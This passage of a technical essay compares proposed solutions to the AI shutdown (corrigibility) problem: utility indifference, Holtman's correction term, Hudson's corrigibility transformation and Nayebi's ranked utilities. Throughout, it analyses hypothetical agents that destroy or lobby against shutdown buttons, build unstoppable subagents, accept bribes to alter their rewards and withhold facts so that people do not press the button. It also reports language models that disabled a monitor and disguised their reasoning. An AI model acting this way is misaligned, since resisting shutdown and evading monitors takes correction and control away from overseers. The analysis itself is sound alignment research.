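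Soares and colleagues thought this problem was harder to fix than managing the news, because utility indifference relies on the refund to balance the two cases. They wrote that Armstrong's original version, which uses a wire that sometimes fails, avoids the problem. That is hard to reconcile with Fallenstein's analysis, according to which the agent in that version chooses its first action using U_N alone, with altered probabilities. Armstrong later wrote that indifferent agents do not create corrigible subagents.

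### Obedience without the correction term

The simple mixture of U_N and U_S does not compensate the agent for utility it loses when the button is pressed. At a 50% chance of a press, the disobedient software has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,995, and the obedient software has an expected utility of about 5. The agent would choose the obedient software even if the chance of a press were two in a billion. According to Arbital, such an agent would write a shutdown function into its own code if it found none.

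But the agent also wants to avoid a press, which would reduce its payoff from 9.999 to 0. Suppose it can destroy the button, and doing so reduces its payoff by 1. It then expects 8.999 with the obedient software and 9 with the disobedient software. So it destroys the button and gives the machines the disobedient software, because it values obedience only while a press remains possible.

Holtman tested a compromise in which the agent receives only part of the correction. His factory agent could build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that made only petrol cars. For the same cost, it could build a subagent that would stop on its signal or one that would never stop. Without a correction, the main agent built the stoppable version but spent most of its time before the button press lobbying to delay it. With the full correction, it was indifferent between the two versions. With 90% of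 the correction, it built the stoppable version but still lobbied in two time steps.

Reducing the correction restores the agent's motive to make the machines obey, but also its motive to prevent a press. In the construction example, with 90% of the correction, a press is worth −1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,010 = −99,991 with the disobedient software and about 9 with the obedient software. The agent therefore has a strong reason to make the machines obey. But even with the obedient software, it loses about 1 unit if someone presses the button, so it will give up a little utility to prevent that.

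Designs that use do(press) can separate them because U_S has a fixed weight whatever the agent does to the button. Carey and Everitt conclude that such agents do not create incorrigible subagents. Such an agent can obey only if some obedient course of action exists. An agent under utility indifference must also remain able to obey after whatever first action it chooses, which Theorem 6 puts in doubt. Carey and Everitt's result for do(press) also requires a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. They prove that such a penalty exists under their other assumptions, but the designer has to find it.

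### The price of obedience

Soares and colleagues concluded that acting exactly like a U_N-maximizer before the shutdown button is pressed is "in direct opposition" to Desideratum 4. A strict U_N-maximizer that expects no press will choose 10 units of U_N without the shutdown behaviour over 9.999 with it. If Desideratum 5 requires that choice, no U can also satisfy the provision reading of Desideratum 4. The conflict disappears if the word "otherwise" in Desideratum 5 gives Desideratum 4 precedence, but the agent then needs a limit on how much U_N to give up to keep the shutdown behaviour.

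In a footnote, Soares and colleagues reject the idea that an agent should preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because such an agent would use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

To see what a limit would involve, suppose the software for a new crane has a 20% chance of ignoring a shutdown command. Each test costs 1 unit of production and halves that chance. After n tests, the agent's score is

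100 − n − λ × 0.2 / 2ⁿ,

where λ is the price the designer puts on losing the ability to shut down the crane. The agent keeps testing as long as another test raises its score.

| Price λ | Tests | Production | Chance that the crane ignores a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 3 | 97 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 93 | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 83 | 0.00015% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | Still above zero |

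Theorem 5 implies the top row, and "at all costs" implies the bottom one. The five desiderata give no reason to choose any particular row in between. Two designers could both claim to satisfy them even if one agent's cranes were more than ten thousand times as likely to ignore a command as the other's.

A designer could avoid choosing how much output to trade for obedience by making obedience a strict condition. Carey and Everitt do this by requiring that the system and its subagents shut down with probability 1. Testing cannot guarantee that for this crane, so the agent cannot build it. If the factory produces 60 units without a crane, the agent gives up 33 units relative to the λ = 1,000 row to remove a risk of about 1 in 640. Few people would accept that trade for a crane, though it may be worthwhile for a system that could do great harm.

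Later designs all use a penalty in some form. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the penalty for creating the wrong kind of agent larger than the whole range of values its original goal can produce, so no gain can outweigh it. Holtman subtracts 10,000 whenever the agent's expected performance after a button press falls below a chosen minimum. The minimum in his simulations is 5, so a fall from 6 to 4 triggers the full penalty but a fall from 100 to 6 triggers none.

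### Penalties that grow with the danger

In an early reply to the paper, the forum commenter lackofcheese, whose agent assumes a fixed chance of shutdown, suggested letting U_S determine how much the agent should sacrifice to keep its subagents obedient. The commenter saw that even this agent might neglect obedience when a lot was at stake under U_N. For example, it might decide that it had to take over the world to save it, start building an army of subagents, and judge that making them obedient was not worth the added risk of failure. Increasing every penalty in U_S would make the agent far too cautious in small decisions, so lackofcheese proposed that a well-designed U_S should penalize large failures of corrigibility more than small ones.

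This does not help an agent with the 2015 correction term. If U_S penalizes the runaway construction machines by a billion instead of a million, f rises by the same amount, so a press is still worth 10. Theorem 6 holds for any U_S, including one that scales its penalties perfectly.

The proposal works better in the commenter's own design, which has no refund. If the agent assumes a 20% chance of shutdown, a gain of g under U_N counts for 0.8g and a penalty of P counts for 0.2P, so the penalty must exceed 4g to outweigh the gain. That means a penalty above 4 for a disobedient crane that saves 1 unit, and above 4,000 for a disobedient army that gains 1,000 units. Penalties of 10 and 10,000 would be enough.

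But the size of g depends on U_N, which the programmers do not trust. Suppose U_N mistakenly assigns the takeover a value of one billion, and leaving out the shutdown feature raises its chance of success by one percentage point. The gain is then 10 million, and the penalty has to exceed 40 million. A penalty scaled to the harm an army could do would be too low, because the required amount also depends on the error in U_N. Soares agreed that it would be hard to make U_S work well alongside U_N.

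### Caring about later goals

In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong argues more generally that an agent that preserves people's ability to correct it must care at least a little about every goal they might later give it. His example is an agent that makes paperclips but may later have to make staples. It can buy shares in a paperclip company or a staple company.

In one version of the example, the agent buys either paperclip shares that it can never sell or ones that it can exchange for staple shares. In the other, it hands its investments to either a subagent that cares only about paperclips or one that will switch to staples when told. The two versions have the same outcomes, so a rule that covers only subagents would treat equivalent choices differently. Armstrong concludes that Desideratum 4 has to be about keeping future choices open in general. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which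 sets out Wentworth and Lorell's two-planner design, makes a similar point. An agent that follows only its first goal until the shutdown button is pressed might build child agents that resist shutdown, or commit itself in other ways that make switching harder.

A general liking for flexibility is not enough, however. Armstrong compares four options:

| Option | Paperclip utility | Staple utility |
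|---|---|---|
| A: buy paperclip shares permanently | 100 | 0 |
| B: keep the option to switch | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C: get slightly more paperclip shares, but destroy Staples United and most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D: cause similar destruction, but keep some choices open | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

Option D has the widest range of outcomes, so an agent that valued flexibility for its own sake might choose it. An agent that cared only about paperclips would also prefer C or D to B, even if its operators were almost certain to switch it to staples.

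A very small concern for staples changes this. Suppose the agent gives staples a weight of ε and paperclips 1 − ε. Option B is worth 100, since the agent can get 100 under either goal. Option D is worth 101(1 − ε) − 999,000ε, which is less than 100 if ε is above about one in a million. Such a small weight is enough only because the harm is so large compared with the gain. If option C instead yielded 200 for paperclips and −1,000 for staples, ε would have to be above 1/12, or about 8%. Like λ in the crane example, ε sets a trade-off, and Armstrong's argument shows only that it cannot be zero.

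The argument assumes that giving an agent more options should never lead to a worse expected outcome. If a designer could ensure that options like C and D never arose, they would not need to make the agent care about staples. Armstrong also warns that the boundaries of his model are very unclear.

Shutdown involves only one later goal, U_S, so the programmers can give it some weight from the start. Theorem 6 shows that an agent under utility indifference gives U_S no weight. Other kinds of correction are harder. Programmers often want to be able to correct an agent because they do not yet know what its goal should be, so they would have to make the agent care a little about goals that nobody has written down.

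### What counts as a subagent?

An evaluator still has to decide which systems must obey the shutdown button. This is easy to decide for software that runs a crane, but harder for a copy of the agent on another computer. The copy may have the same U, but it will keep working after a press if nobody connects it to the original button. It might still satisfy Desideratum 1 with respect to its own button, even if nobody knows that button exists.

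Holtman gives an example in which a penalty fails to cover a subagent. His shutdown reward counts finished petrol cars. A subagent that makes only petrol engines produces no finished cars, so the main agent loses nothing by making it unstoppable. A penalty for every unstoppable subagent would cover this case, but someone would first have to define "subagent" and "stopped" without leaving loopholes.

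Holtman also imagines a hobby club, founded and subsidized by the agent, where people enjoy building petrol engines for the agent's cars. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent will probably stop the subsidy. It is less clear whether it should also disband the club, or stop the members from starting another with their own money. The same question applies to a firm the agent has hired. Holtman suggests starting from property rights, so that the agent has to stop only what it owns. This would protect the club, but an agent could then evade the requirement by selling an unstoppable crane to the firm before anyone pressed the button.

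Another of his suggestions, which needs no definition, is for society to make sure that parts with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest on the market. Theorem 6 would then help the designer, because an agent under utility indifference will choose obedient machinery if it saves even 0.001 units, although the agent still places no value on obedience. The saving would have to apply to everything the agent might build, including software it can write itself.

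### Whose button must it obey?

"Shutdown commands" could mean commands from the programmers or from the agent that built the subagent. Holtman's stoppable assembly line obeys the main agent, which passes on the stop signal. In his simulation, the agent with the full correction sends that signal only after the stop button is pressed, and a delay means the line makes another 10 petrol cars before it stops. If the main agent breaks down, people may have no way to stop the line. An evaluator who requires each subagent to respond to people directly would reject this arrangement even if the main agent always passed on the signal.

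Armstrong (2017) points out in *Corrigibility thoughts II* that an agent may also replace the human operator with a robot that presses the button in the same circumstances, if the design defines correction only as a physical event such as a button press. An agent that wants to protect its correction system may even consider this prudent, since people die. The crane would still obey its button without any person controlling it.

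A commenter on *Corrigibility thoughts II* suggests defining an agent's operator as whoever created it. The first agent's operators would then be its programmers. But if subagents inherit this definition, each one's operator is the agent that built it, so a subagent such as a crane could obey its operator while ignoring every human command.

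## Testing claims that a design meets all five

Three designs are claimed to satisfy all or most of the five desiderata: Holtman's corrected agent, the goal transformation that Rubi Hudson proposed in 2025, and Nayebi's ranked utilities. Each has supporting proofs, but the proofs use different wordings of the desiderata and different assumptions.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman keeps close to the 2015 wording, including the verb "incentivize". His sixth desideratum covers maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. In his factory example, shutting down means switching from making petrol cars to making electric ones.

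An agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People are slowly deciding that they want no more petrol cars, and if the agent does nothing to influence them, they press a button at the end of step 6. After the press, a petrol car is worth −2, while an electric car is still worth 1. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Its lobbying power is the number of steps by which one such action moves the press.

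Without a correction term, the agent obeyed the button but lobbied to delay the press at every lobbying power above zero that Holtman tried. At a power of 5, it lobbied about once every five steps, and nobody pressed the button before the run ended. Holtman could stop the lobbying by manually setting the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one.

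His correction term does this balancing automatically. Like the device that adjusts Bob's pay, it calculates the compensation at the moment of the press:

f(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x).

Here x is the state of the world when someone presses the button. V_N(x) is the total reward that an agent with only the normal reward function could expect from then on, and V_S(x) is the same total for an agent with only the shutdown reward function. Both totals discount each later step by a further 10%. If we ignore the end of the run, petrol cars bring in 20 per step, so V_N = 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200, and electric cars bring in 10 per step, so V_S = 100. After a press, the agent earns 100 from electric cars and receives a correction of 100, for the same total it would have earned from petrol cars. Lobbying would therefore gain the agent nothing and lose it a car. The corrected agent did not lobby at any of the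 five powers Holtman tested, from 0.2 to 5.

The result depends on calculating the correction from the right moment. In another simulation, Holtman started the calculation one step before the press, and the agent lobbied for an earlier press when its lobbying power was 1 or more. If the agent's last action was to lobby, the calculation counted that step's nine petrol cars at 2 each in one total and at −2 each in the other. The agent received the difference, 18 − (−18) = 36, as an unearned bonus, so it lobbied to get the bonus sooner.

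### Pressing, disabling and gambling

The agent has to give up a car to lobby, but it may be able to influence the button in other ways without giving up anything. It leaves its button alone if interfering would lower output, but presses or disables it if doing so would raise that step's output by 1%. If output would stay the same, it is indifferent. The agent satisfies the "no payment" reading of Desiderata 2 and 3, because it gives up nothing to change the chance of a press, but it fails the "no effect" reading.

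To make interference harder, Holtman suggests that a remote centre keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to go on using its normal reward function. People press the button by telling the centre to stop sending them, and the agent can disable the button only by forging the signature or stealing the key. This is sensible engineering, but it makes Desiderata 2 and 3 depend on the factory and its surroundings as well as on U. A designer would have to show that the agent could never gain by interfering, even in ways that nobody has thought of.

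Holtman also simulated the scheme with the coin and the arm. The agent can gamble one step's production for a chance of 20 cars, twice the normal output, but gambling also builds an arm that presses the button if the agent loses. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%. With Holtman's correction, it refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and gambled at 60%, as it would if the arm did not exist, so his correction removes the motive for managing the news.

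The agent still builds the arm whenever the odds are good enough, and Holtman counts this as a failure of Desideratum 3. An evaluator who uses the "no intention" reading could disagree, since the agent builds the arm to make the bet and gains nothing from the button press. Holtman expects the failure to disappear if building an arm uses resources and the agent can make the same bet without one.

### A utility function inside the world

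In the 2015 model, nothing the agent does can alter its utility function U. Holtman argues that this partly explains why utility indifference failed Desideratum 4, since an agent has no reason to protect something that cannot be damaged. In his own model, the reward function is part of the state of the world, so the agent, an attacker or an accident could change it. The agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, including futures in which a successor has a different one.

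This gives the agent a reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down properly is worth 3 under the shutdown reward, so the correction is 10 − 3 = 7. If the agent tampers with its shutdown reward, its successor will handle a press badly and earn only 1 under the original shutdown reward. The correction is still 7, because V_S assumes an agent whose shutdown reward is intact. A press is now worth 1 + 7 = 8 instead of 10, so the agent is better off leaving its shutdown reward alone. Holtman proves that this incentive exists whenever a press has some chance of happening, provided the altered successor also meets his conditions for corrigibility.

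The argument does not extend to machinery. If the agent gives its construction machines software that ignores shutdown commands, even an agent with an intact shutdown reward could not stop them. V_S therefore falls by the full amount of the damage, and the correction adds the same amount back, as in Theorem 6. So putting the reward function inside the world helps with successors, but not with subagents such as the machines. For subagents, Holtman relies on his penalty for losing the means to shut down, and he expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop.

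A large enough offer can outweigh even the agent's reason to protect its reward function. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. Each car is worth 2, so the penalty raises the number needed by 5,000. He warns that a much larger penalty could lead the agent to devote heavy resources to protection from unlikely hazards such as meteorites. It would also make extortion easier, because the agent would hand over two cars if someone made even an implausible threat to rewrite its rewards.

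### What Holtman's proof assumes

Holtman's main proof covers Desiderata 1 and 5. It has three conditions, which apply whether the agent has the full reward function, only the normal one or only the shutdown one:

- The agent always chooses an action that is certain to leave its reward function unchanged.
- A reward function gives the same scores whichever reward function the agent has.
- The rest of the world behaves in the same way whichever reward function the agent has.

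The bribe breaks the first condition. Breaking the third leads to what Holtman calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a device that reads the agent's reward function and slows electric car production if it finds only the shutdown reward. The device never goes off for the real agent, which always has the full function, but it would sabotage the imaginary agent used to calculate V_S, which has only the shutdown reward. In the earlier example, suppose this lowers V_S from 100 to 20. The correction rises from 100 to 180, while the real agent still earns 100 from electric cars, so a press is worth 280 instead of 200. In Holtman's simulations, the agent built the device and lobbied for an earlier press. He gives a revised correction that removes this incentive and needs only a version of the first condition.

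The proof of Desideratum 5 compares the agent with one that keeps its normal reward function after people press the shutdown button. An evaluator who wants the agent to plan with accurate beliefs about shutdown would fail the agent. In one run, it stops production in step 6 to build a faster petrol line that it never uses, although it can predict that people will press the button at the end of that step.

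Holtman's 2020 revision also mentions a case from another of his papers, in which an agent that provably satisfies all six desiderata may still do some "lobbying for other reasons". For example, suppose a publicity campaign raises output from 10 cars per step to 11 and also happens to delay the button press. An agent with only the normal reward would run the campaign, so Holtman's version of Desideratum 5 requires his agent to run it too. Whether this violates Desideratum 2 depends on whether the evaluator looks at the agent's incentives or its effect on the button.

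### The 2021 exchange about the abstract

Holtman wrote in his abstract that his safety layer "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". In an online discussion in 2021, Yudkowsky called the abstract's claims very large and said he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them, though he had not yet looked at it. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had read about six pages, thought Holtman had shown that an agent satisfied a formal property, but that this property might correspond to corrigible behaviour only in certain situations. He added that nobody knew how to reliably identify an event such as a button press in an advanced agent's model of the world.

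Holtman replied that he had taken five properties from the 2015 paper, added a sixth, and proved that his agent met them within stated limits. He said he had never guaranteed zero risk. He wanted any press of the button to stop the agent, so it did not need to tell a human hand from a falling rock. He preferred an occasional accidental shutdown to relying on the agent's judgement in an emergency.

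Turner's interpretation of the abstract was natural, since the abstract says that an agent "will not resist" correction. Holtman's reply describes the work more accurately but still overstates it, because his proofs cover only Desiderata 1 and 5 and the incentive to preserve the shutdown reward.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026), Hudson claims to meet Desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 and offers an extension for Desideratum 4. The paper's summary of the desiderata omits the word "incentivize", but the proofs are about incentives, because they concern which actions are best for an agent with a given goal. The proofs replace the button with updates, including shutdown requests, that developers send through designated channels.

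The transformation starts with any goal and gives the agent a new option: with every action, it can refuse updates at no cost. It then replaces the original goal with one that scores actions as follows:

score of an action that refuses updates = Q,

score of the same action if it accepts updates = Q + δ.

Q is the total reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused updates and kept pursuing that goal. The bonus δ is any positive number. The agent receives the score when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and ignores the scores of later actions.

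In Hudson's grid example, suppose that reaching the target is worth 10 by the direct route, with a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way, and 9 after a detour to the button that disables requests. With δ = 1, the scores are:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept requests | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
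| Detour and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Detour and accept requests | 9 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

The transformed agent goes directly to the target and accepts any request. It can refuse requests freely, so it has no reason to take the detour, and the bonus makes accepting better than refusing. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also has no reason to stay on to collect more bonuses, because later scores do not count.

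### What the predictions are conditional on

Q describes an imaginary agent that refuses every update. Requests still arrive at their real rate but have no effect. An arm that triggers a request after an unlucky coin toss therefore doesn't raise Q, and the agent does not manage the news.

The predictions also have to leave out any penalty for refusing a request. If they include programmers who would cut the power after a refusal, the agent has a reason to persuade the programmers not to make a request, as Taylor's agent did when its button might jam, even though it would have accepted the request. The goal would still count as corrigible under Hudson's definition, because persuasion is the best action whether or not updates can change the goal.

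Hudson acknowledges two other limits. If the agent loses nothing by preventing updates, the transformation gives it no strict reason to allow them, so developers should make sure that it always loses something by disrupting a channel. The agent may also prevent a shutdown as a side effect of its work. Like Holtman's agent, it satisfies the "no payment" reading of Desideratum 2 but not the "no effect" reading.

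Only requests made through designated channels count for Desideratum 1. The agent may resist attempts to stop it in any other way, and in one of Hudson's experiments the intended behaviour includes disabling an undesignated shutdown signal. This helps if the signal comes from an intruder, but not if it comes from a bystander who sees an accident about to happen and can't use the official channel. The agent also doesn't need U_S, because an update replaces its goal. The developers still have to decide what the agent should do with a half-finished building under the new goal.

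The extension for Desideratum 4 needs a list of actions that create the wrong kind of agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests that developers could approximate this list in the short term by listing every action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The approximation would not include building a conventional control program that runs a crane and ignores shutdown commands.

The theorem relevant to Desideratum 5 assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent's goals themselves, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The second assumption resembles Holtman's third condition. Under these assumptions, an agent with the transformed goal does as well by the original goal as an agent that still has it, counting only what happens up to the first request. In the earlier example of two jobs, the agent chooses the one that ends at midnight,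 even if people will probably shut it down that afternoon. This choice satisfies Hudson's version of Desideratum 5 but would fail a version that requires accurate beliefs about shutdown.

### Hudson's experiments

Hudson trained agents on a grid where two tiles could each trigger a shutdown, but only one did so through a designated channel. Each tile worked 90% of the time, and the agent could press a button to disable either one. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the tile's 90% limit. Each alternative agent did so in fewer than 10%. One alternative could not refuse requests, and this forced obedience to Desideratum 1 led it to violate Desideratum 2 in 62.5% of runs by pressing the button that disabled designated requests.

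In another experiment, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make the agent collect only ripe fruit. An ordinary agent refused the update, and one that could not refuse learned to avoid the fruit that triggered it. When fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted an update in 95% of test episodes, compared with 74% for an agent that received a large reward for being updated. These results support the theory in small worlds, where the agent had few options and refusing an update had no further consequences.

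The experiment with language models provides weaker evidence. Hudson gave three models coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would stop them if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When told to pass the tests without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor 73% of the time. When Hudson applied the transformation through the prompt, the rate was 1%. But the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the drop may show only that they followed a direct instruction.

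The models' attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell from 17% to 0.1%, although the prompt did not directly forbid disguise. Kimi-K2.5 made nearly all of the earlier attempts. The models still cheated on the tests 92% of the time, but this does not count against the transformation because it leaves the original goal unchanged.

### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi's paraphrase turns most of the 2015 list into rules of conduct. Its third item forbids the agent to "seek" to press its own button, which suggests a test of intention. Nayebi's theorems use a third set of definitions, based on a game between an assistant and a person.

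In each round, the assistant can send a message and then disable its off switch and act, wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person replies "on" or "off". The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities:

- **Deference:** 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
- **Switch access:** 0 if the assistant leaves the expected working order of the switch as it would be if it did nothing, and less if it changes it.
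- **Truthfulness:** 1 if everything the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- **Low impact:** 0 if the assistant leaves a set of auxiliary measures unchanged, and less if it changes them.
- **Task:** the ordinary goal, limited to values between −B and B.

The weights have to be far enough apart. With B = 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 work if the smallest possible change in impact counts as −1. The assistant's lowest possible score if it waits is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and its highest possible score if it acts without approval is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so it always waits. Nayebi's first theorem uses this kind of comparison to cover Desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 for a single round.

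A weighted sum is still a single utility function, but Nayebi's impossibility proof does not apply to it. That proof assumes the agent can raise its own rewards, while the theorems about the weighted sum assume a reward for waiting for approval and fixed bounds on every reward.

### What Nayebi's theorems establish

For Desideratum 1, Nayebi proves that the assistant has an incentive to ask first. When the person replies "off", the rules of the game shut the assistant down, so U does not have to reward shutdown at that point. An evaluator who follows the 2015 wording would still need evidence that an agent would choose to shut down when it had other options. A drawback of asking first is that a person has to approve everything the assistant does.

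For Desiderata 2 and 3, the assistant leaves the switch working and tells no lies, but it can still influence the person's answer. In the extended version of the paper, Nayebi explains that the assistant chooses the truthful message with the highest expected task utility, given the person's likely reply. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. If the assistant reports only that a plan will double production, the person approves it 90% of the time. If it also mentions that the plan might poison a river, the person approves it half the time. Both messages are true, but the first has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.5, so the assistant doesn't mention the river.

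Nayebi expects the low-impact utility to block truthful messages that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on the auxiliary measures the designer chooses. One of his examples measures whether someone could switch the assistant off. A misleading message need not affect that, because it changes only whether they want to. If the measures give the two messages the same score, the assistant has an incentive to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, which violates Desideratum 2 as the 2015 paper worded it.

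If U_N is wrong, the assistant withholds the facts that would have led the person to press the button. Calling U_N the "intended" utility makes this problem easy to miss, because it suggests that U_N is right and the assistant is only winning approval for a good plan.

Desideratum 4 enters the theorem for several rounds through an action called "spawn", which creates new agents. Nayebi defines the action so that these agents inherit the assistant's values. This gives the right result for agents created that way, but it assumes Desideratum 4 instead of deriving it from an incentive. The definition would not cover a firm that the assistant hires to build a crane.

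The same theorem allows for errors in learning and planning, and bounds the chance that the assistant will act without approval, lie or have too large an impact. For the bound to hold, the benefit of behaving well now must outweigh anything that could happen later. Writing γ for the discount factor and α1 to α5 for the weights, the low-impact utility needs a margin greater than

2(α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5) · γ / (1 − γ).

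Nayebi concludes that γ must be below 1/3 at best, unless the designer clips the rewards. The ranking of the weights makes the limit stricter. The margin is at most α4, and the sum in brackets exceeds 4α4 because the first three weights each exceed α4. The requirement therefore implies 1 > 8γ / (1 − γ), or γ < 1/9.

An agent with such a low γ gives little weight to future rewards. At γ = 0.1, a reward two rounds away counts for 1% as much as one now. The bound also multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. Over ten rounds at γ = 0.1, this factor is 1,111,111,111, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the error is about a billion times smaller than the margins. The single-round theorem does not have this problem.

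### Why no general test exists

Nayebi also considers agents that attackers have altered, and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program and disables its own off switch only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent will disable its switch could also predict whether any program will finish. Predicting that is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

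The result rules out a universal test, but people can still prove that a particular design meets a particular standard. Nayebi also proves that an efficient randomized check exists if the evaluator considers only a fixed number of steps. However, a check that covers 1,000 steps would not detect an agent that disables its switch at step 1,001.

The table shows what each design's proofs or simulations support, and which readings would change the verdict.

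| | Holtman | *Corrigibility Transformation* | Nayebi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Close to the 2015 list, plus a sixth item | A short summary, with proofs about which actions are best | A paraphrase, mostly as rules of conduct |
| Main assumptions | The agent keeps its reward function, and interfering with the button never pays | Refusing updates is free, and preventing them costs something | Rewards stay within bounds, and the agent heavily discounts later rounds |
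| Desideratum 1 | Proof: after a press, the agent acts as if it had only the shutdown reward. Undecided if shutdown must also be safe | Proof: the agent accepts requests through designated channels. Fails if every attempt to stop it counts | Proof: the agent asks before acting, and the game's rules stop it. Unproved if U must reward shutdown |
| Desideratum 2 | Simulations: the agent gives up nothing to delay a press. Fails if it must have no effect on the button | Proof: the agent gives up nothing to avoid updates. Fails if it must have no effect on them | Proof: the agent leaves the switch working. Fails if selective truths count as preventing a press |
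| Desideratum 3 | Simulations: the agent gives up nothing to cause a press. Fails if a good gamble includes the arm | Proof: the agent gains nothing by changing its own goal. Fails if side effects count | Proof: the agent neither switches itself off nor lies. Fails if selective truths count as causing a press |
| Desideratum 4 | Proof: successors keep the shutdown reward. Unproved for subagents that do part of a task | Proof: holds if developers can list the actions that create the wrong kind of agent | Holds by definition for agents that the assistant spawns. Unproved for other systems |
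| Desideratum 5 | Proof: the agent acts as if a press would not change its reward. Fails if it must plan for shutdown | Proof: the agent loses nothing before the first request. Fails if it must plan for shutdown | Proof: the agent maximizes the task utility within the other limits. Fails if it must act like a U_N-maximizer before a press |
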